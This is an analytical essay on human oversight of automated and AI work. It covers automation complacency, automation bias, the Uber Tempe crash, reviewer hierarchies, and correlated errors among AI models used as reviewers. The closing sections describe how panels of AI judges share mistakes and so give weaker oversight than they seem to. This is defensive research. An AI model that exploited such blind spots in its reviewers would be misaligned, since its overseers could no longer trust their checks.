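The model's most doubtful assumption is that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. If machines match the consultant's old quality on five steps, output rises 32-fold, because the consultant does each of the other five twice as well. This makes little sense if quality means the chance of doing a step correctly, since someone who already chooses the right question 95 per cent of the time cannot become twice as likely to choose it.

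The next table uses the same model, except that quality is capped at 1. It shows how high the machine's quality must be, again as a percentage of the consultant's old quality, before the average value of the report rises.

| Steps handed to machines | No ceiling | Ceiling, consultant used to succeed 50% of the time | Ceiling, consultant used to succeed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 63% |
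| 5 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 9 | 77% | 93% | 99% |

The focus effect almost disappears for a consultant who was already 95 per cent reliable before machines took over five of the ten steps. Even perfect work on the other five raises the value of the report by only 29 per cent, so the report still gets worse if the machines are much less reliable than the consultant was. The effect is much larger for someone who used to rush and got half the steps wrong. The focus argument is therefore strongest for overloaded workers, such as a doctor with six minutes per patient, and weakest for experts who already had enough time.

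The value of a checking step is also limited, because a check can recover only the value that errors have destroyed. Suppose a perfect report is worth $100,000, and extra time lets the partner catch and repair 80 per cent of faulty drafts instead of 50 per cent. If the consultant's question is right, the improvement is worth about $11,000 per report when machines do the other nine steps with 95 per cent reliability each, and about $2,600 when they do them with 99 per cent reliability.

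### What else can happen to the freed hours

Gans and Goldfarb assume that workers spend the freed hours on the same unit of work, but an employer may prefer to use them to produce more units. With quality capped at 1, a consultant who is 95 per cent reliable after ten hours on a step needs about ten and a half hours to do it perfectly. If machines take over five steps, they free 50 hours, but fewer than three of those hours can improve the original report. The consultant can spend the other 47 on a second report. If machines take over nine steps, they free 90 hours, of which only about half an hour can improve the original report.

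These figures follow from the model's assumption that quality rises in a straight line until it reaches the ceiling, but the last few errors may take much longer to remove. If doubling the time on a step instead halved its failure rate, twenty hours on each of five steps would raise their joint quality from 77 to 88 per cent, an improvement of about 14 per cent. Spending the extra hours on a second report would double the number of reports. As long as customers will buy them, the firm has good reason to produce more reports, and the consultant then makes more decisions with no more time for each.

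If the ministry wants only one report, the firm can either produce a better report or pay for fewer hours of work. Competition on quality favours the better report, but the firm has little reason to pay for the extra care if a client cannot tell a careful recommendation from a hasty one.

Workers have their own preferences about how to use the time that automation frees. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) finds in a survey that some of it becomes rest. Some may go to the wrong task, a possibility Gans considers in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*. An employer can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task, but cannot easily stop someone from spending longer on a task they enjoy. A consultant who loves making charts might spend the freed hours on charts and give no more attention than before to choosing the question. The employer then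 has another reason to automate the charts, which is to stop the consultant from spending time on them.

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that when automation breaks up a job, employers may combine the remaining tasks into one broad role or split them among specialists. If AI reads the scans, a hospital might ask the radiologist both to advise other doctors and to oversee the AI model, or it might give the oversight to someone else. In the broad role, some of the time saved on scans goes to new work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarises a related result by Garicano, Li and Wu that AI can take over one task and leave the person with a narrower job if the tasks are only loosely connected. Tasks that strongly complement each other are more likely to stay in one job.

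The worker may also lack ability rather than time. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode on Kremer's paper, Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss whether people can move their abilities between tasks as easily as their hours. Benzell's example is basketball, which rewards both height and agility. If height stopped mattering, tall players could not convert their height into agility. Similarly, a consultant who was mainly good at analysis may have plenty of time to choose the question and still choose badly.

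The model also treats the worker's skill as fixed, although people often learn one task by doing another. Fradkin gives the example of editing a podcast transcript, which is easier for someone who took part in the conversation. Philip Trammell's working paper *Workflows and Automation* builds a theory of adoption on this kind of learning. In his theory, when practice at one task improves performance on related ones, automating the first few adds little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them by hand to stay good at the rest. Automating the remainder adds more, because nobody needs the practice any longer. Gans and Goldfarb's focus effect works in the opposite direction for the first few tasks, since they expect the worker to benefit from giving them up.

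### When machines reach the last step

Even where the focus effect works as intended, workers gain only until a machine can do the final task. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) models a task with two complementary sub-tasks. People and machines can replace each other in both, except that under partial automation only people can do one of them. Machines first replace people in the other sub-task, and labour's share of income falls. Once everyone has moved to the sub-task that only people can do, further automation makes their work scarcer relative to the machines' work, so wages and labour's share rise. Under full automation, machines eventually do that sub-task too, and labour's share falls towards zero.

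The reversal can be sharp. In the example of framing and drafting, tenfold growth in drafting raised framing's share of the revenue to 91 per cent. If machines then add 90 units of framing to the people's ten, finished work increases more than fivefold, but the people's share of the revenue falls to 5 per cent. Each unit of their framing is then worth what it was before drafting grew.

Growiec illustrates the change with photography. Kodak automated gradually and employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while Instagram was founded by a team of fifteen and sold for over $1 billion two years later. The comparison leaves out the employees of other companies who made the phones and networks Instagram depended on. His other example, Amazon's displacement of the bookseller Borders, has a similar weakness because Amazon needed many warehouse workers. Neither Instagram nor Amazon removed every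 human step from its industry, so these cases are weak evidence for the model's prediction about full automation.

Suppose machines do nine steps of a $100,000 report with 99 per cent reliability each, and a consultant with plenty of time does the tenth perfectly. If no machine can do the tenth step, about $91,000 of value depends on the consultant. If a machine can do it with 90 per cent reliability, replacing the consultant costs the firm about $9,100 per report, and at 99 per cent it costs about $900. The step is still as important, because an error there, such as asking the wrong question, ruins the report. But with the 99 per cent machine available, the firm will not pay the consultant much more than the machine's price plus $900. Gans makes the same distinction when he notes that a worker's contribution may become more valuable even as the firm's alternative improves.

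Jobs with many tasks should disappear later than jobs with few, but quickly once they begin to. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), the chance that machines can do a whole job is β^τ, where β is the share of all tasks that machines can do and τ is the number of core tasks in the job, each drawn independently from all tasks. For a job with ten core tasks, the chance is 0.1 per cent when machines can do half of all tasks, 35 per cent when they can do 90 per cent, and 90 per cent when they can do 99 per cent. The core tasks of a real job are often similar, so machines may become able to do them together, which makes some jobs disappear earlier and others later.

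Employers' incentives make the last stage more abrupt. Imas's essay uses a hypothetical in which automating a task costs $10 million. An employer who spends that money while the worker has nineteen other tasks must keep paying the salary, but saves the salary if the task is the only one left. One reader of the essay concluded that office workers will become more and more valuable until they suddenly stop being valuable.

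Bottlenecks may also attract investment in automating them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they accumulate data. When tasks are complements, those with the least data limit output, so investment flows to them and automation spreads until it covers every task. By contrast, progress in what machines already do well tends to help people. *The Turing Valley* (2024) models people who take on the problems AI has failed to solve. Their wages rise when AI improves at what it does well, but may rise or fall when it improves at what it does poorly.

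How long the rising phase lasts depends on which tasks machines remain unable to do. In 2015 Autor thought that automating work that requires flexibility, judgment and common sense remained immensely difficult, but AI systems have since taken over a good deal of such work. New tasks can extend the phase if only people can do them at first. Growiec warns against counting on this, because in a fully automated economy machines could do the new tasks from the start.

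## The case that people do worse as more depends on them

Gans and Goldfarb expect people with fewer tasks to do them better. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, expected the opposite in industrial plants where a computer runs the process until something goes wrong and an operator has to step in. She argued in *Ironies of Automation* that the more advanced the control system, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be, and that automation also makes the operator less able to provide it.

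### What designers leave to the operator

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to remove them, but the operators still have to do whatever the designer cannot work out how to automate. They end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and often little support. Most of these tasks are monitoring the automatic system or taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while beginners make the output swing back and forth around the target. Operators who have only watched for years may have become beginners again, and when they have to take over, the process is probably behaving strangely. Their knowledge of the plant also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge feared that automated plants relied on skills their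 operators had gained from manual work, and that the next generation would never acquire them.

Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Besides, a firm installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those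 decisions. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The partner who signs the ministry's report is in much the same position if the AI system has analysed more data than anyone at the firm could read.

Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. Her paper argues from other people's studies, many of them small. Later experiments isolated specific ways a person monitoring automation can fail, and they support some of her claims better than others.

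### Complacency

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions that the routine detected stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

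After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at detecting its failures than people with the changing one. Parasuraman and his co-authors called this complacency. The constant condition included poor routines as well as good ones, so the experiment is better evidence about steady automation than about highly reliable automation.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether the routine was reliable or not. This fits badly with Bainbridge's view that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, although the half-hour sessions hardly exceeded the limit she gives. The result suggests that complacency depends on having something else to do. A partner may read the draft well with an afternoon set aside for it, but probably not between client meetings.

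### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume all is well when it gives no alert, despite other evidence that the machine is wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

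Eighty students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge entered a red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced these events and how to respond to them. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction another six times.

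Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka also gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses out of six would make it 59 per cent. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

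Blind faith in the aid does not explain this, because the students thought it announced about 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, students with the aid got more right overall, about 89 responses out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it. They got 94 per cent of events right when the aid worked and only 47 per cent when it failed, so its 12 failures account for more than half of their errors. If those two rates held for a less reliable aid, it would still improve the total as long as it failed on fewer than about 23 per cent of events. Automation bias can therefore make people much worse at catching the machine's errors even when they make fewer errors overall with the machine than without it.

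Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. The participants were students using joysticks, not pilots, but the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners.

### The prevalence effect

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without a machine to rely on. In a 2005 experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Jeremy Wolfe asked people to search mock X-ray images of luggage. When targets were rarer, people spent less time searching and were more likely to miss them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained observers can miss 40 per cent or more of targets when targets appear in a tenth of images or fewer. Some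 of these misses are hasty responses, which people can correct if they are allowed to change their last answer.

*The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, and found that as items become rarer, the detection rate falls roughly with the logarithm of their frequency. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that the detection rate was 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent for items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

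When errors are rarer, a higher miss rate does not necessarily mean more misses. Suppose an item is in 1 per cent of bags and screeners miss it 8 per cent of the time. It then gets through in 8 bags out of 10,000. If it is in 0.15 per cent of bags and they miss it 73 per cent of the time, it gets through in 11. The calculation is rough because it treats the cut-offs for the two groups of items as typical frequencies. But on these figures, errors could become almost seven times rarer without any fewer getting past the reviewer.

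### When careful checking stops paying

Reviewers may also check less because they bear the cost of checking and other people bear most of the cost of errors. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability e, and the partner catches and repairs it with probability x. The effort costs the partner ½cx², so each further improvement in x costs more than the last. If the error gets through, the partner loses b, while everyone together, including the partner, loses L. The partner's choice then follows in three lines:

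Partner's expected cost = e × b × (1 − x) + ½ × c × x²

This is lowest when c × x = e × b

So x = e × b / c, up to a maximum of 1

The best x for everyone together is e × L / c, again capped at a maximum of 1. If errors become half as common, a partner who was below the maximum catches half as large a share of them, even though each missed error does as much damage as before.

In the table, an error costs everyone combined $100,000, of which the partner bears $5,000. With c at $2,000, catching every error would take $1,000 worth of the partner's effort. Machines do nine steps, and the consultant has chosen the right question.

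| Reliability of each machine step | Drafts with an error | Share of errors the partner catches | Share it would be best for everyone to catch | Reports sent out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 37% | 92% | 100% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 8.6% | 22% | 100% | 6.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.9% | 2% | 45% | 0.9% |

When the machines improve from 95 to 99 per cent, the share of faulty reports that reach the ministry more than doubles. The partner saves about $800 worth of effort per report, while the expected loss from errors rises by about $4,000. In this model, better machines lead to more faulty reports as long as the partner catches between half and all of the errors. Below half, further improvements reduce the number of faulty reports, because there are few errors left to miss.

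The value of a little more care shows the gap between private and social stakes. With machines at 99 per cent, catching one more error in every hundred is worth about $86 per report to everyone together, but only about $4 to the partner. Both amounts shrink as the machines improve, and the partner's share stays at a twentieth of the total.

These numbers are invented, and a real partner might also care about the firm's reputation or take pride in the work. The model also implies that a large enough reward can make up for rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* offers some support for this, since people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when rewards were equal. But frequency had the stronger effect when the two conflicted, so incentives are probably only part of the explanation.

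### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the person in the driver's seat had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, note unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had covered it about 50,000 times.

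The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software did not recognise that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the driver take control. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact and began to slow the car gradually.

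The driver's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up about one second before the impact, too late to help. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe.

About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control within three seconds when the system alerted her that it was disengaging. But much like the students who made errors of omission, she missed an event that the system did not alert her to in time. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It also said she had earlier looked down deliberately for 26 seconds, which is more like the partner's choice to read less carefully than like a lapse of attention in a laboratory.

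The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had begun removing the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash, and its supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing cameras. The NTSB also cited Arizona's light supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs, as contributing factors.

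### Whether better jobs would fix the problem

People who design work can reply that these are partly failures of job design. Uber gave one person a dull task, hardly checked whether she was doing it, and relied on her to brake when the software did not. After the crash, the company brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also began leaving the Volvo's own emergency braking on during tests. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements without any help from the driver. Remedies that try to restore people's attention have weaker support.

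Adding a second person, the obvious remedy, did not help in Skitka's experiment or in Wolfe's search experiments. Skitka had 144 students do the flight task alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. A second operator in the car might still have discouraged the driver from watching television, but none of these experiments tested that.

Instructions also have little effect. In Skitka's experiment, neither adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages nor telling students they must check every instruction made a difference. Explaining automation bias to students reduced errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though Skitka's result suggests they can reduce part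 of it.

Making people accountable also had disappointing results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some airline-type "glass-cockpit" pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

Planted test errors have somewhat better support. Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down and mixing in common targets. The only one that worked was giving people bursts of trials with many targets and telling them how they had done, though it also produced more false alarms. A firm could copy this by occasionally giving the partner a batch of drafts with planted mistakes and then revealing the mistakes. These would probably have to resemble the real ones, because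 players in the luggage game adjusted their search to the frequency of each item. Practice at spotting invented references may not help a partner notice that the analysis used the wrong year's data.

Bainbridge warned against the related idea of deliberately making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert. She argued that operators would stop trusting the computer, and cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Separate test batches might avoid this, since the partner would know that the mistakes came from the test, not the AI system.

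Mackworth's half hour and the 20 minutes in the complacency experiment suggest that people should change tasks at least every half hour, before their attention fades. After the crash, Uber limited its drivers to four hours behind the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two. This may help with tiredness, but two hours is much too long to prevent this kind of lapse. The complacency experiment did not test whether someone fresh would do better at monitoring.

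Active tasks have some experimental support, since people caught more failures when the routine's reliability kept changing. *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, discusses adaptive automation, in which tasks can pass back and forth between person and machine, as a way to keep the benefits of automation with fewer of its drawbacks. Bainbridge suggested a simpler approach, which was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. Similarly, a consulting firm could have the partner write one section of each report from the original sources. The partner would then have a reason to open the sources and might notice if the draft had misused them, but the firm would lose some of the time it saved through automation.

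## The case that a human check is only one safeguard among several

A reliability engineer would not count the partner's reading as one more step in producing the ministry's report. In Kremer's formula, any step can ruin the report. The partner's reading matters mainly when an earlier step has already ruined it. Let Q be the share of drafts that reach the partner without a fault, and c the share of faulty drafts that the partner catches and repairs. Then:

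Share of reports sent out with a fault = (1 − Q) × (1 − c)

Average value of a report = V × [Q + (1 − Q) × c]

A small increase in c adds V × (1 − Q) times that increase to the expected value. The cross derivative is −V, so reliable machines and a careful partner are substitutes, like Kremer's two pilots. If the consultant has chosen the right question, the firm will tolerate two faulty reports in 1,000, and each of the nine machine steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the partner has to catch 98 per cent of faulty drafts. If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, the partner has to catch only 78 per cent of them.

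The table shows what happens when the firm also produces more reports. Each faulty report that reaches a client costs $100,000.

| Reliability of each machine step | Drafts | Faulty drafts | Share the partner catches | Faulty reports sent out | Total value of catching one more fault in every hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 8.6 | 80% | 1.7 | $8,600 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0.9 | 80% | 0.2 | $900 |
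| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9.0 | 80% | 1.8 | $9,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9.0 | 60% | 3.6 | $9,000 |

Better machines cut the value of the partner's care by about nine-tenths, and a tenfold rise in volume restores it. If the partner then starts to miss more at that higher volume, perhaps because faults have become rare, twice as many faulty reports go out as before the machines improved. A client who buys one report is still much safer, because the risk of a fault falls from 17 in 1,000 to 3.6, but the firm is worse off because it has to answer for all the reports.

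Sending out more reports does not restore the return on each reading, however. If reading a draft takes $1,000 worth of the partner's time, it is worthwhile when the machine steps are 99 per cent reliable, because it prevents an average loss of $6,900. It is not worthwhile when they are 99.9 per cent reliable, because the average loss prevented is then only about $700. At that higher reliability, the firm would do better to have the partner read only the riskiest drafts. If software could pick out a tenth of the drafts that contained half the faults, reading each of those would prevent an average loss of about $3,600.

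Like any other step, the partner's reading can spoil a sound draft. If each machine step is 99 per cent reliable, a partner who catches 80 per cent of faults does more harm than good by ruining more than 7.6 per cent of sound drafts. If each machine step is 99.9 per cent reliable, that limit falls to 0.7 per cent.

### One check for a whole chain

So far the firm has kept the same division of work while its machines improved. Demirer and colleagues model a firm that also chooses where to put its checks. A person takes a fixed time to do a step by hand. If AI does the step, the person spends some time prompting and checking each attempt, which succeeds with probability q. The person repeats this until the AI succeeds, so the expected time is the time per attempt divided by q.

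For an AI chain, with its single check at the end, the expected time is:

Time to prompt and check the last step / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

The firm chooses the arrangement that takes the least human time. Each attempt at a chain needs one check, however long the chain is. But a longer chain succeeds less often, so the person has to repeat that check more times.

The model's main numerical example has three steps. The table takes the unit of time to be an hour.

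| Step | By hand | To prompt and check one AI attempt | AI's success rate | Expected time if AI does this step separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides about each step separately, a person does the first two by hand and AI does the third, which takes 35.4 hours in total. If AI does all three in a chain, the chain succeeds only about 26 per cent of the time. But each attempt takes the person four hours, and the chain needs 3.9 attempts on average, so the total is 15.6 hours. The firm therefore gives the second step to AI even though a person could do it in about half the time, because doing it by hand would break the chain and the firm would again have to spend 25 hours on the first step.

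This result does not depend much on the generous assumption that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. The chain would still beat the separate steps if each check took nine hours instead of four.

A more serious problem is that the person in this model never accepts a failed attempt. Suppose that the person catches only 80 per cent of failures and accepts the rest. The share of accepted work that is faulty is then:

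(1 − Q) × (1 − c) / [Q + (1 − Q) × (1 − c)]

For the three-step chain this is 37 per cent, because the person has to reject so many failures before getting a success. If AI does only the third step, the figure is 2 per cent, assuming the person makes no mistakes in the manual steps. The careless checker also finishes the chain in 9.9 hours instead of 15.6, so a manager who measured only time would think the work had improved.

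Better AI can therefore make each check more important if it leads the firm to use a longer chain. Demirer and colleagues give an example with one step that is hard for AI and one that is easy. As AI's general quality improves, the firm at first gives it only the easy step. AI's work fails about 8 per cent of the time just before the firm switches to a chain of both steps, and about 61 per cent of the time just after, because the work now includes the hard step. The person checking, who used to reject the work occasionally, now has to reject most of it. Further progress makes failures rarer again, until the firm finds it worthwhile to lengthen the chain once more.

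In the long-run version of the model, firms also redesign jobs, and wages depend on the skills a job requires. The person who checks a chain needs only the skill to check its last step, so the firm may hire someone less skilled. That is risky if the fault lies in an earlier step, such as the analysis.

### Where people use AI

Demirer and colleagues test three predictions of the model on two sets of data. The first covers 872 occupations in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of jobs and their tasks. Human raters had judged which tasks AI could speed up, and records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude showed which tasks people used it for. O*NET does not order the tasks, so the researchers had a language model do so. The second set covers 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and after-sales service, whose steps practitioners had already put in order. The researchers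 matched each step to the most similar O*NET task and gave it the same labels. This left 4 per cent of steps marked as done by AI, compared with 13 per cent in O*NET.

The first prediction is that AI will do steps in consecutive runs. The average run was 1.45 steps long in O*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages are higher than they would be if the steps were randomly rearranged, but with averages this low, more than half of the runs must have been single steps.

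The second prediction is that AI is more likely to do a task if it also does the neighbouring ones. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI use in the task just before or just after raised the probability by about 11 percentage points. This fell to 4 to 6 points when the researchers adjusted for differences between groups of occupations or types of activity. With the same adjustments, AI use two steps away made almost no difference. The business-process data contained too few similar steps to repeat this test.

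The third prediction is that people use AI less when the steps it could do are scattered. In one of the model's examples, two of four steps suit AI. If these alternate with the other two, the firm does all four by hand, which takes 28 hours. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the firm can chain them and the total falls to about 24 hours. In the business processes, people used AI less when the suitable steps were more scattered, even among processes with the same share of suitable steps. In O*NET there was no clear relationship. Demirer and colleagues think the language model's ordering may have been too rough to reveal one.

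All three results are associations, and they are better evidence about where people use AI than about where they check it. The Claude records do not show whether anyone passed the output of one task into the next without reading it. Two neighbouring tasks might both involve AI because the same enthusiastic employee does them.

### Two reviewers in series or in parallel

A firm that does not trust a single check can add another. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared two ways of combining fallible reviewers. In a hierarchy, the reviews are in series and a project needs every reviewer's approval. In a polyarchy, the reviews are in parallel and a project needs only one approval. If each reviewer independently approves a project with probability p, two in series approve it with probability p², and two in parallel with probability p(2 − p).

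Suppose a reviewer approves 95 per cent of sound drafts and 20 per cent of faulty ones. The next table applies these formulas to 1,000 drafts, 86 of them faulty, from machines whose steps are 99 per cent reliable. In the last row, two reviewers in series form a pair, and a second pair reviews whatever the first pair rejects.

| Arrangement | Sound drafts rejected | Faulty reports sent out |
|---|---|---|
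| One reviewer | 46 | 17 |
| Two in series | 89 | 3 |
| Two in parallel | 2 | 31 |
| Two pairs | 9 | 7 |

Sah and Stiglitz choose between series and parallel reviews by considering the drafts on which two reviewers would disagree. If the firm would lose money on average by sending these out, it should put the reviews in series. In this example, it would lose money if a faulty report costs more than about three times what a sound one earns. With machine steps at 99.9 per cent, that threshold rises to 33 times, because most disagreements would then be about sound drafts.

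Cheap AI drafting, however, makes a second veto easier to justify. If the firm can replace a rejected draft for $2,000, a mistaken rejection costs only that much. Even with the better machines, a second veto is then worth adding if a faulty report costs more than about $66,000, not counting the reviewer's time.

Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of fallible reviewers, arranged like the two pairs, could screen perfectly, and that only the cost prevents it. Each extra safeguard also makes the others less important. If a second reviewer in series catches 80 per cent of faulty drafts, the first reviewer's care in catching faults is worth only a fifth as much. But these results assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Skitka's pairs of students missed as much as students working alone, which suggests that the mistakes of people sharing a task may not be independent.

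### When the second reviewer is another AI

AI could make extra layers of review very cheap, but several AI reviewers may all miss the same fault. Software written by people has had the same problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

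If two reviewers each miss a share m of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss the same fault with probability:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of faults and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, 13 per cent get past both, and if the correlation is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first one missed.

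The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which Hossain, Yousefi and Lim asked AI models to judge which of two responses was better. On one dataset, recent GPT, Claude and Grok models were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the study's measure, the three supplied about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

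More accurate models also tend to share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. The overlap was greater among accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this trend, since good models would all be marked wrong on those questions.

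Asking the same model again helps very little. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject claims, solutions and computer programs. Repeated answers from one model were nearly identical. The researchers also inferred hidden scores from the votes, and these had a correlation of about 0.6 between families of open-weight models, which anyone can download. At that correlation, their formula implies that a majority vote would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time, even with an unlimited number of models that were each right 80 per cent of the time.

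A better voting rule can still help. Li and Hai set the number of approvals required according to the losses caused by each of the two kinds of error, which reduced expected losses by 13 per cent compared with majority voting. Also allowing for the correlations reduced losses by only another 3 per cent of the original amount.

Using different models has some benefit. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 43 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57 per cent. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Hossain and colleagues found that weaker open-weight models shared few errors with the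 leading ones. Adding them to a panel of three leading models doubled its independent information, but made its majority vote less accurate on one of two datasets.

Adding a human reviewer to an AI reviewer could catch more faults than adding a second AI, even if the human misses more faults when working alone. Suppose the first AI misses 20 per cent of faults. Adding a second AI with the same miss rate, whose misses have a correlation of 0.56 with the first's, leaves 13 per cent of faults undetected. Adding a person who misses 40 per cent, independently of what the AI misses, leaves only 8 per cent. This advantage shrinks if the person sees that the AI has approved the draft and checks it less carefully.

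*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 study, suggests that a person could also help by choosing between models' answers. A majority vote of fifteen models answered 84 per cent of legal questions correctly, and the best single model answered over 90 per cent, but for 98 per cent of the questions at least one model was right. A lawyer who could tell which model to believe would therefore have done better than any of the models.

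Giving the reviewer outside information also makes a check more independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no separate specification can only compare a program with itself. Checking each reference in the ministry's report against a library catalogue would catch an invented book, even if its title was plausible enough to pass every AI reviewer.

### Human verification as the scarce input

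In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion from the engineers. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of it people can verify. In their model, work by AI agents adds to output only if somebody can afford to check it.

A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker. That cost falls with more computing power and knowledge. The cost of verifying the result is:

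Expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

A programmer learns within moments whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was worth backing. Experience helps experts predict the outcome sooner, but it also raises their wages. If an expert with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing "runaway risk zone" of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms will still automate many of them, because other people bear part of the loss when something goes wrong.

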